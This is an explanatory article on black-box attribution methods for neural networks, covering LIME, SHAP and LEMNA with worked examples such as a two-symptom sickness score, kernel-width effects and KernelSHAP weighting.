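# Black-box attribution for neural networks: LIME, SHAP and LEMNA

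## What a black-box attribution is and how one is made

Black-box attribution is a family of techniques for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model without looking inside it. An analyst feeds the model many altered copies of one input, records how the output changes, and uses those changes to score each part of the input. The techniques work on any model that turns an input into a number. They are usually applied to neural networks, which have so many learned parameters, often millions or more, that reading them reveals very little about why an input led to a particular output. The best-known black-box methods are LIME and SHAP. A later one, LEMNA, adapts the approach to sequences such as the bytes of a computer program.

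### Scores for one prediction

An attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, giving each feature's contribution to one prediction. A feature can be a symptom in a patient's record, a word in a review, a patch of an image or a byte in a file. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has the flu. The attribution has positive scores for sneezing and headache and a negative score for the absence of fatigue, which counts against flu. A doctor can compare this short list with what she knows of the disease and decide whether to trust the prediction. The list can also expose a fault in the model. If patient ID numbers correlate with the diagnosis in the training data, the model may learn to use them, and the ID number then gets a high score.

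The model is a function f, the input is x = (x₁, …, x_d), and the attribution is a vector (a₁, …, a_d) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to f(x). Because a contribution has to be measured against something, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution relative to a baseline, a second input that represents the absence of the features. For an image classifier they suggest a black image. In most methods the scores divide up the difference between the two outputs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give the example of a Titanic passenger with a predicted 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Being female is the only feature with a positive score. Travelling third class has a negative score, and being an adult has a slightly negative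 one.

Attribution scores depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, with an input in which both equal 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit, because changing only one of them to 1 leaves the product at 0. Against (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit, because the first equals 1 in both the baseline and the input. Each result is correct for its own baseline. The paper also uses "explanation" as a broader term than "attribution", one that includes rules, similar past cases, and accounts of what would have changed the outcome.

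A global description covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, such as how much a flu model's accuracy across all patients depends on knowing whether they have a headache. An attribution is local, so headache may get a large score for one patient and almost none for the next. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature that matters globally may not matter for a given prediction, and vice versa. One attribution therefore describes the model's behaviour only for one input and perhaps its close neighbours.

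### Who can see inside the model

A black-box method only sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. A white-box method uses the model's weights (its learned parameters) or its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as one input number changes slightly. Auditors call a partial view of the internals grey-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives sampling probabilities and some internal activations as examples.

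The developer of a model has white-box access. A company that deploys somebody else's model usually holds the logs and prompts but not the weights, which *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes as grey-box access. The same paper places outside regulators in the black-box category. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) instead places regulators in the grey-box or white-box category, and lists outside researchers, civil society and ordinary users as having black-box access. The papers probably differ because the forensics paper is about an agency that arrives after an incident and depends on the model's owner for any further access. Current practice is closer to the forensics paper's view. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside evaluators of the most advanced models often get only black-box queries, at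 the developer's discretion. Models with downloadable weights are the exception, because anyone who downloads one has white-box access.

The user of a remote service can thus run little besides black-box methods, and even these may be difficult to run. An attribution compares hundreds or thousands of outputs, on the assumption that they all came from the same model. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that evaluators complain of very low query rate limits and of providers that switch to a weaker model under heavy load without telling anyone. A switch during a run would mix the effect of changing the input with the effect of changing the model.

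Attribution also needs a number to track. For a classifier this is usually the probability of one class, which attribution researchers treat as an ordinary black-box output. People who evaluate language models define black-box access more strictly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), for example, counts log-probabilities as grey-box access. For services that return only text, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a network on prompts and their responses. This network scores how well a prompt's sentences fit those of a response, and they use the scores to train a second network to pick out the influential prompt sentences.

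Someone who has a network's weights has less reason to use a black-box method. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, observe that malware detectors and similar systems often compute the prediction and its explanation in the same place, where the network is available. A black-box method then approximates a function that a white-box method can work on directly. A black-box method can still be preferable, because many white-box methods fit only certain kinds of network, and security analysts often work with ready-made models whose design and training data they do not fully know. Štrumbelj and Kononenko add that a user who replaces one model with a better one of another type can keep the same explanation method and compare the two models' scores.

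Black-box methods are usually compared with two white-box methods. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient for each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the feature's input and baseline values. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. This method passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons while keeping the total constant.

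Two kinds of network matter most in the security applications LEMNA was designed for. A multilayer perceptron passes a fixed-length list of numbers through several layers, and each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a memory of earlier elements. That memory makes its predictions harder to explain, because the effect of each element depends on what came before it.

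### The common procedure

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examined 26 explanation methods and found that they all remove some features and observe how the model's behaviour changes. The methods differ in how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they study, and how they summarise the results.

1. Choose the features. They need not be the numbers that the model itself takes in. A text classifier may convert each word into a long list of numbers, but the analyst scores whole words; in an image, the analyst scores patches of similar pixels. This choice limits what the explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no list of present and absent patches could explain.
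2. Draw masks. A mask is a list of ones and zeros saying which features of the input are kept (1) and which are removed (0). With M features there are 2^M possible masks, which is four for two features and more than a million for twenty, so for anything but a short input the analyst draws a sample.
3. Put in replacement values. Most models cannot accept an input with holes in it, so something has to fill the place of each removed feature: zero, an average, a grey patch, or a value drawn from data. The replacement values play the part of the baseline.
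4. Query the model with every altered input and record the outputs.
5. Fit or average. One option is to fit a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the complex model's output from the mask. The other is to average how much the output changes when a given feature goes in.
6. Read the scores, which are the surrogate's coefficients or the averages. A positive score means that the feature pushed the output up, and a negative one that it pushed it down.
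7. Test them, for instance by removing the features with the highest scores and checking that the output really moves.

The masks have to remove features in combination. Removing one feature at a time would take far fewer altered inputs, only as many as there are features, but it can miss features that are redundant with each other. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the expression "1 OR 1", which is 1 if at least one of its two parts is 1. If you hide either part alone, the value is still certain to be 1, so each part wrongly seems irrelevant. Only hiding both reveals that they matter. This kind of redundancy is common in real inputs. For example, a review may call a product terrible in three different ways.

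### From game theory to LEMNA

The oldest idea used in black-box attribution is a rule from game theory, published by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing a group's joint winnings among its players according to what each adds to the others. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the rule to single predictions of any classifier, treating the feature values as the players and the change in the prediction as the winnings. The exact calculation goes through every subset of features, so they also showed how to estimate the result by sampling.

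In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which does not use game theory. It fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs on altered inputs, giving more weight to inputs closer to the original. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) combined LIME with the game-theoretic approach under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They showed that LIME, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling approach and four other methods all use a surrogate of the same form, and that a regression like LIME's produces Shapley values if the weights are chosen differently.

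LIME and the usual versions of SHAP treat features as independent when they alter an input. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, objected that this assumption suits program code badly, because the meaning of a byte depends on its neighbours. They also objected to LIME's use of a single linear model to approximate the network's behaviour near the input. LEMNA (Local Explanation Method using Nonlinear Approximation) combines several linear models and encourages adjacent features to have similar scores. One of the networks they tested it on finds where functions start in compiled programs.

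### The additive form and a first puzzle

The surrogate that Lundberg and Lee identified is a sum:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ

Here z is a mask over M features, zᵢ is 1 if feature i is kept and 0 if it is removed, and the sum runs from i = 1 to M. The number φ₀ is the surrogate's output when every feature is removed. Each φᵢ is the amount that feature i adds when it is kept, and the list (φ₁, …, φ_M) is the attribution. A second function, h_x, turns a mask into an input by filling in the replacement values, so g(z) is close to f(h_x(z)) for a good surrogate. When all features are kept, h_x returns the original input x. SHAP requires the surrogate to match the model exactly on x, so φ₀ and the scores must add up to f(x). LIME does not require this.

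The form is easy to read because every feature has a single number that stays the same whatever else is present. Models need not behave that way. Lundberg and Lee use a small example, a sickness score computed from two symptoms:

| Fever | Cough | Sickness score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | 5 |
| no | yes | 5 |
| yes | yes | 2 |

There are only four masks, so no sampling is needed, and "removed" means that the symptom is absent. Even so, no additive surrogate can reproduce the table. Matching the first row requires φ₀ = 0, and matching the next two requires a score of 5 for each symptom. The surrogate then gives 10 for a patient with both symptoms, but the model gives 2. Each symptom's effect depends on whether the other is present. This is called an interaction, and the additive form has no term for it.

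A patient with both fever and cough has a score of 2. Without the fever, the score would be 5, so the fever seems to have lowered it by 3. But if a healthy person develops a fever, the score rises by 5. The same is true of the cough. Lundberg and Lee gave this case to 30 people recruited online and asked them to divide the credit for the score of 2 between the two symptoms.

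## Fitting a local linear model with LIME

In the fever and cough example, LIME would use regression to fit an additive surrogate. No additive surrogate matches all four rows of the table, so the fit must be wrong on some of them, and the analyst's settings determine which ones.

### The algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input x as the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

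Here L measures how badly g matches f near x, π_x sets what counts as near, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The definition allows decision trees or lists of rules as surrogates, but the 2016 paper uses only linear models. The algorithm has six steps.

1. Divide the input into features: the distinct words of a text, or the patches of an image, known as superpixels. The original input becomes a mask of all ones.
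2. Draw N masks. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the public LIME software does this for text. It first draws how many words to remove, with every number equally likely, and then draws which ones. A word that occurs ten times disappears from all ten places. For images, according to Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, the software flips a fair coin for each patch.
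3. Build the altered input for each mask and record the model's output. LIME explains each class of a classifier separately.
4. Weight every altered input with the proximity kernel, π_x(z) = exp(−D²/σ²). D is the distance from the original, and the width σ sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. The paper suggests Euclidean distance for images and cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, for text.
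5. Choose K features. The aim is a surrogate with at most K non-zero coefficients that minimises the weighted squared loss, Σ π_x(z)(f(h_x(z)) − g(z))², summed over the N masks. Trying every set of K features would take too long, so the algorithm uses the lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients. A heavy penalty holds them all at zero. As the penalty eases, features enter one after another, and the algorithm stops at K.
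6. Fit the surrogate again with those K features alone, by weighted least squares. The lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps, and the second fit undoes the shrinkage. The new coefficients are the scores.

The paper's first example is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the high-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

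### The two-symptom score by hand

With only two symptoms, all four masks can enter the fit once each, and there is no need to limit K. By symmetry both symptoms get the same score, φ. If all masks have equal weight, the squared error is

φ₀² + 2(φ₀ + φ − 5)² + (φ₀ + 2φ − 2)²

which is smallest at φ₀ = 2 and φ = 1. Each symptom gets +1. The surrogate predicts 4 for the patient with both symptoms, where the model gives 2, and it is also off by 2 on each of the other three rows.

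If the weight instead halves for each symptom removed, the actual patient has weight 1, the two patients with one symptom have weight 1/2 each, and the healthy person has weight 1/4. The minimum moves to φ₀ = 32/9 and φ = −1/3. The surrogate's prediction for the patient improves to 2.89, but each symptom now counts as evidence against sickness, even though only the kernel has changed.

If removing a symptom multiplies the weight by w, each symptom's score is (5w − 3)/(1 + w). With Euclidean distance between masks, D² is the number of symptoms removed, so w = exp(−1/σ²).

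| Width σ | w | Score of each symptom | Surrogate's prediction for the patient (model: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 1 | +1 | 4 |
| 1.40 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.13 |
| 1.20 | 0.5 | −0.33 | 2.89 |
| 0.66 | 0.1 | −2.27 | 2.07 |

With a very wide kernel, a symptom's score is the average output with the symptom minus the average output without it: (5 + 2)/2 − (0 + 5)/2 = 1. As the kernel narrows, the score approaches this patient's output minus the output with that one symptom removed, 2 − 5 = −3. Both scores describe the model correctly, but over different ranges of inputs. At a width of about 1.40, both symptoms score zero, even though they are the only inputs the model uses.

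The analyst would have noticed the problem by checking the surrogate's fit. The surrogate accounts for only 11% of the variation in the four outputs with equal weights, and less than 2% of the weighted variation with the halving weights.

### Choosing the features

Words and image patches are easy to interpret, and there are few of them. The photographs Garreau and Mardaoui used averaged about 60 patches each, compared with some 90,000 pixels, so a thousand masks cover the possible combinations of patches far better than those of pixels. Patches can also help explain a mistake. When Google's Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, LIME highlighted the fretboard.

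The scores depend on how the software divides the image into patches. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one patch, that patch scores 1 and the others score 0, as they should. If the shape spreads over p patches and the kernel is wide, each of those patches scores about 1/2^(p−1), even one that contains only a sliver of the shape. With four patches, each scores about 1/8, the scores add up to about 1/2, and the surrogate predicts about 0.31 for an image on which the detector outputs 1. The prediction is too low because the detector needs all four patches at once, and the linear surrogate can't represent that interaction.

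LIME's scores also depend on what replaces a removed patch. The 2016 paper greys out removed patches, whereas the software by default fills each with its own average colour. A patch of nearly uniform colour then hardly changes when LIME removes it, so it may score close to zero even if the model depends on it.

This helps explain the sepia example of Ribeiro and colleagues, in which the tint covers the whole photograph. If removed patches are replaced with grey, each removal weakens the tint slightly, and all the patches get similar small scores. If each removed patch is filled with its own average colour, it stays brown and the output may hardly change. Neither result would show a reader that the tint matters. An analyst could add the tint as a separate feature, but would first have to suspect that it mattered.

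### Tables of numbers

A patient's age has no obvious "removed" state, so the version of LIME for tables builds its masks from ranges of values. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default procedure. The software divides each feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. For every altered row, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that bin. The mask has a 0 where the new value falls in a different bin from the original and a 1 where it falls in the same bin, so even a "kept" feature gets a new value.

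Binning makes the result easier to read because each score belongs to a statement such as "feature 3 is between 1.5 and 7.8". But two inputs whose features all fall in the same bins get the same scores, apart from sampling noise, even if the model treats them very differently. The scores may also change sharply when a feature value crosses the edge of a bin. The software draws each feature separately, so it can combine values that never occur together.

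The number of bins can even reduce a feature's score to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that, for a linear model with coefficient λ, the score tends to λ times the average difference between the mean sampled value in the input's own bin and the mean in each of the other bins. Take a feature spread evenly from −10 to 10 and an input with the value 1. With four bins, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, the input falls in the third bin, and the score is 3.33λ. With five bins, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the input falls in the middle bin. The differences cancel, so the score is zero for any λ.

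### What the scores converge to, and the kernel width

LIME draws its masks at random, so its scores vary from run to run. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the scores converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, and derived formulas for those values. Under these formulas, a feature that the model does not use scores zero, and a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model. With a wide kernel, a feature's score is proportional to the model's average output when that feature stays in its original bin, minus the model's overall average output.

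Garreau and von Luxburg's first analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), showed that LIME can miss an important feature at some kernel widths. It covers a simplified version of LIME for tables, which measures distance between the feature values themselves. They explained the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, which uses two of the ten available features. At a width of 1, the first feature scored about 11.4, the second about −4.1, and the other eight zero. LIME found the right features but gave them scores of different sizes, although the model weights them equally strongly. At a width of 0.53, the second feature's score was zero but the first's was not, so a reader would have wrongly concluded that the model ignored the second feature.

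This exact failure does not occur in the default software, which counts the features that have left their bins. With that software, a linear model's scores do not depend on the width, but non-linear models are still affected. In a model trained on data about wines, Garreau and von Luxburg found a feature whose score changed sign with the width. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the score of the word "came" in a text was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default width for text is 0.25, and they knew of no principled way to choose the width.

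LIME's default settings give substantial weight even to heavily altered inputs. The software uses 2σ² instead of σ² in the kernel and, for both text and images, measures distance as the cosine distance between masks. At a width of 0.25, a text that has lost a tenth of its distinct words gets a weight of 0.98, and one that has lost half of them still gets 0.50. The weight depends only on how many distinct words are missing, so removing "not" lowers it as much as removing "the". For tabular data, a typical altered row has three quarters of its features in new bins and still gets more than half the weight of the original.

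Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels and consider the default for tables satisfactory, because the sign changes seem to occur at small widths. At very small widths, almost no altered input gets any weight, and all the scores fall to zero. (This doesn't happen in the hand calculation above because it omits the software's small penalty on large coefficients.) *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) objects that the default, which it gives as three quarters of the square root of the number of features, is too wide to be local. The objection is fair if the analyst wants to know what small changes to this input would do. A wide kernel instead measures average effects over heavily altered inputs, which are more stable.

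*Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody knows the true local importance of the features in a real application, so there is nothing to tune the kernel width against. Sarpong and Commey treat the choice of neighbourhood as an assumption that a study should report along with its scores. An analyst can also reuse the recorded outputs to repeat the fit at several widths, without querying the model again. If a score changes sign between reasonable widths, its sign is weak evidence about the model.

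### The number of features and of samples

K is kept small so that people can understand the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that nobody can take in hundreds of contributions, and they used 6 or 10 features in their experiments. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) cites psychological studies that put the limit at four or five interacting variables. A small K has a less obvious drawback in the text version. The software first draws the number of words to remove, so words tend to be present or absent together, and the K chosen words pick up part of the effect of those left out.

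Using more samples brings the scores closer to their limits but requires more queries. The software defaults to 5,000 samples for text and tables and 1,000 for images. On a laptop in 2016, explaining a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) with 5,000 samples took under three seconds, while one explanation of the Inception network took about ten minutes. Settings vary widely in practice, which makes LIME results hard to compare. For example, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 samples and a width of 0.1.

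Someone with access to the network's gradients may not need 1,000 queries. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that for smooth models, LIME's image scores resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch, which they computed with 20 gradient evaluations. They took the top five patches from each method and divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.99 for a network with a single hidden layer and 0.35 for Inception, where chance would give about 0.05, so the two methods are not interchangeable on large networks.

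### How well the surrogate matches the model

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is strongly curved even close to the input, there may be no linear surrogate that is faithful to it. Drawing more samples does not help in that case, because the scores converge to the best linear fit, which is still poor. They suggest measuring the surrogate's error on the altered inputs and showing it to the user. Another remedy is to use a different kind of surrogate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) notes that decision trees are a common choice, and HF-LIME, the method proposed in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, reduced the surrogate's error by 64.8% on average compared with LIME. *Which LIME Should I Trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's variants, observes that poor fidelity can also come from badly chosen samples or features, which a better surrogate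 would not fix.

The surrogate can be wrong even at the input it explains, as it was for the patient with both symptoms. Koriche and colleagues found that LIME systematically misses the model's output at the explained input, and they proposed surrogates that must match it exactly. LIME sometimes had a lower average error than these surrogates over the altered inputs, which they attribute to LIME not having to match the model at this one point. In the two-symptom example, with equal weights, requiring the surrogate to give 2 for the patient changes each symptom's score from +1 to −1/3.

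The main evidence that LIME finds the right features is a 2016 test on small text classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs. They restricted the models to at most 10 words per prediction, so they knew which words mattered. LIME, with 15,000 samples and K set to 10, recovered over 90% of these words on average for both model types and both sets of reviews. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect.

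The test conditions suited LIME. The models used single words as features, as LIME does, and K equalled the largest number of words a model could use. The test also ignored the size and sign of the scores, which the kernel width can change.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested LIME on a harder task. They generated data with eight features and used the first three to divide it into six regions. Within each region, a separate linear rule with three active features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. In several regions, LIME mostly selected the features that divide the data and missed those in the local rule. When they made the sampling range ten times narrower for one of these points, LIME clearly identified the three active features. The forest may not have learned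 the rules exactly, which could explain part of the mismatch. But samples drawn at the default range cross into other regions, so the dividing features do affect their labels. LIME's explanation fitted the area it sampled, which was much larger than the one Zhang and colleagues meant to explain.

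## Dividing the output among features with SHAP

LIME's scores for the two symptoms changed with the kernel width, which the analyst has to choose. SHAP removes that choice. Lundberg and Lee listed properties that an attribution should have, then derived from them both the scores, which are Shapley values, and the regression weights.

### Orders of arrival

Suppose all the features are removed, then added back one at a time in random order. Each feature gets credit for the change in the model's output when it is added. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

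Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S are kept and the others are removed. In the sickness example, v is 0 for no symptoms, 5 for either symptom alone and 2 for both. Two symptoms can arrive in two orders:

| Order | Credit to fever | Credit to cough |
|---|---|---|
| fever, then cough | 5 − 0 = 5 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| cough, then fever | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| average | 1 | 1 |

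Each symptom therefore gets ½(5 − 0) + ½(2 − 5) = 1. The starting value of 0 plus the two scores is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, which is the model's output for this patient.

With three or more features, some sets precede a given feature in more orders than others do. *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020) describes three musicians who earn $900 as a trio. Musicians 1 and 2 would earn $800 as a duo, 1 and 3 would earn $600, and 2 and 3 would earn $400. None of them can play solo. The musicians can join in six orders. Musician 1 joins first in two of them and adds nothing. In one order she joins musician 2 and adds $800, and in another she joins musician 3 and adds $600. In the remaining two she joins last and adds $500. Her average is $400, and the same calculation gives musicians 2 and 3 $300 and $200, respectively.

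The general formula for M features is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the amount that i adds when it joins S. The first bracket is the share of all M! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Those members can arrive in |S|! orders, and the features that come after i can arrive in (M − |S| − 1)! orders. For musician 1, the shares are 2/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/6.

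Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the same factor as 1/M divided by C(M − 1, |S|), the number of sets of size |S|. This form shows that the formula averages over the sets of each size and then over the sizes, so all sizes count equally. With 20 features, the empty set has as much weight as all 92,378 sets of nine other features combined.

The formula printed in the 2017 SHAP paper pairs the factor with the wrong sets, so it should not be used to program the method. For the two symptoms, it requires the factorial of −1, which is undefined. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a University of Amsterdam thesis, gives another example, where the printed formula produces scores that add up to 1 instead of 2.

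### The same example under LIME

SHAP always weights +5 and −3 equally when it averages them. LIME's scores for the two symptoms are also averages of +5 and −3, but its kernel sets the proportions, which are one third and two thirds with the halving weights.

LIME with equal weights uses the same proportions and also gives each symptom +1, but its surrogate starts from φ₀ = 2 instead of 0.

| Patient | Model | LIME surrogate, equal weights | SHAP surrogate |
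|---|---|---|---|
| neither symptom | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| fever only | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| cough only | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| both symptoms | 2 | 4 | 2 |

SHAP's surrogate is exact in the first and last rows but off by 4 in the other two, so its total squared error is twice LIME's. SHAP's scores divide up one output correctly, but they poorly approximate what the model would predict for a patient with only one of the symptoms.

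With more features, LIME and SHAP give different scores. For the detector that needs a whole shape to be lit, with the shape spread over four patches, LIME gives each patch about 1/8, for a total of only about 1/2. SHAP gives a patch credit only when it is added last of the four, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so each patch scores 1/4 and the total is 1. LIME's scores are close to what game theorists call the Banzhaf value, which, as Sarpong and Commey explain, gives equal weight to every set instead of every order.

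### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee ask for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the scores and the starting value add up to the model's output for the original input. In symbols, f(x) = φ₀ + Σφᵢ, with φ₀ = v(∅).
- Missingness: a feature that was already absent from the original input scores zero. If x′ is the mask of the original input, then x′ᵢ = 0 implies φᵢ = 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set, its score does not fall. If v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v′) ≥ φᵢ(v).

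Missingness matters only when the original input has gaps, such as a failed measurement. When the original mask is all ones, as in the examples here, the property holds automatically. To illustrate consistency, suppose a new model outputs 4 instead of 2 for patients with both symptoms. Fever still adds 5 on its own, but it now lowers the output by only 1 when the patient already has a cough, so its score rises from 1 to 2.

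Lundberg and Lee state that the Shapley values are the only additive attribution with all three properties. They rely on a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young, which also requires symmetry, meaning that two features must get the same score if they add the same amount to every set. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed that symmetry does not follow from consistency, contrary to what Lundberg and Lee thought.

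Their counterexample uses one fixed order of arrival instead of averaging over all orders. If fever always arrives first, it scores +5 and cough scores −3. These scores add up to 2 and satisfy consistency because each is the amount that the symptom adds to one particular set. But the model treats the two symptoms identically, so nothing justifies the difference. Van Batenburg proved a corrected theorem with symmetry as a fourth property. The correction does not change any SHAP score, but an argument for SHAP based on only three properties is incomplete.

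Uniqueness is easiest to understand from Shapley's original proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline. It uses a slightly different list of properties: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features score the same, a feature that never changes the output scores zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores. Any v can be broken into pieces that each add a fixed amount only when every member of some group is present. The sickness score has three such pieces: +5 for fever, +5 for cough and −8 for having both. The properties allow only one way to divide each piece, which is equally among the members of its group. The −8 is therefore split into −4 for each symptom, so each symptom scores 5 − 4 = 1.

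SHAP thus divides an interaction equally among the features involved, adds each share to the feature's own effect, and reports only the total. A model with no interaction that added one point per symptom would also produce scores of +1 and +1 for this patient.

### What the theorem takes as given

The theorem applies only once v is fixed, so someone must first define the model's output for every set of kept features. So far, we have treated removed symptoms as absent. Suppose instead that the analyst fills them in at random from a population in which each symptom is present 50% of the time, independently of the other. With nothing kept, the average output is (0 + 5 + 5 + 2)/4 = 3. With one symptom kept, it is (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5. Each symptom's Shapley value is then ½(3.5 − 3) + ½(2 − 3.5) = −0.5. Adding both values to the average output gives the output with both symptoms kept, 3 − 0.5 − 0.5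 = 2.

The sign has changed, even though the model and the patient are the same and both attributions have all the required properties. The first attribution compares the patient with a healthy person, and the second with an average member of the population. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that their result holds for a given way of turning masks into inputs. They define v as the model's expected output given the kept features, which is hard to compute when features depend on one another.

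Once v is fixed, the uniqueness theorem settles how to divide the output, whereas a LIME user has to choose both the replacement values and the kernel. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore go too far when they conclude that the variety of published definitions of v makes the uniqueness result meaningless. But the theorem doesn't help in choosing v. Its properties also apply to v and not directly to the model, so under some definitions a feature the model never uses can get a non-zero score.

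The list of required properties is also a choice, and a different list can lead to a different attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model (x₁ + x₂)³, which outputs 216 for the input (5, 1), with a baseline of zero. Shapley values attribute 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂, while integrated gradients attributes 180 and 36, the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs. Integrated gradients has its own uniqueness theorem, whose required properties include this kind of proportionality. Both attributions add up to the output, so the choice between them depends on their other properties.

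### KernelSHAP

Calculating Shapley values directly requires v for all 2^M sets. KernelSHAP instead finds them with a regression like LIME's, which can also be run on a sample of the masks. It chooses φ₀ and the scores to minimise

Σ π(s) · (v(S) − φ₀ − Σφᵢ)²

The outer sum runs over the masks, and the inner one over the features i in S. The weight of a mask that keeps s of the M features is

π(s) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

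where C(M, s) is the number of masks that keep s features.

When s = 0 or s = M, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. Any error on those two masks would make the sum infinite, so the surrogate has to match them exactly. This gives two constraints, φ₀ = v(∅) and φ₀ + Σφᵢ = f(x), and the second is local accuracy. A program can use the constraints to eliminate φ₀ and one of the scores, then fit the remaining M − 1 scores as usual. It can also replace the infinite weights with a large number. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for R and Python, suggests a million.

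For the two symptoms, the constraints are φ₀ = 0 and φ_cough = 2 − φ_fever. The two remaining masks each have weight 1/2, so the error is ½(5 − φ_fever)² + ½(3 + φ_fever)², which is smallest at φ_fever = 1.

We can derive the weights by comparing any two features i and j, following the approach sketched in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025).

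1. At the minimum, with the total of the scores held fixed, moving a little credit from j to i cannot reduce the error. The weighted errors on the masks that keep i must therefore have the same sum as those on the masks that keep j.
2. Masks that keep both features appear in both sums and cancel. The rest form pairs, T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j}, where T is a set of other features. The masks in a pair are the same size, so they have the same weight.
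3. Solving for the scores shows that φᵢ − φⱼ is a weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) over all sets T, with weights proportional to π(|T| + 1).
4. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives an average of the same differences, in which each T has weight 1/[(M − 1) · C(M − 2, |T|)].
5. The two averages agree if π(s) is proportional to 1/C(M − 2, s − 1). The differences between scores then match those between the Shapley values, and the constraint on the total fixes the scores themselves.

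*KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) uses this simpler weight, which is M times the one above. Multiplying every weight by the same number does not move the minimum. Van Batenburg gives a full proof using matrix algebra.

The table shows the weights for four features, alongside LIME's default weights for a text of four distinct words:

| Features kept | Number of masks | KernelSHAP weight per mask | LIME weight per mask |
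|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | almost 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

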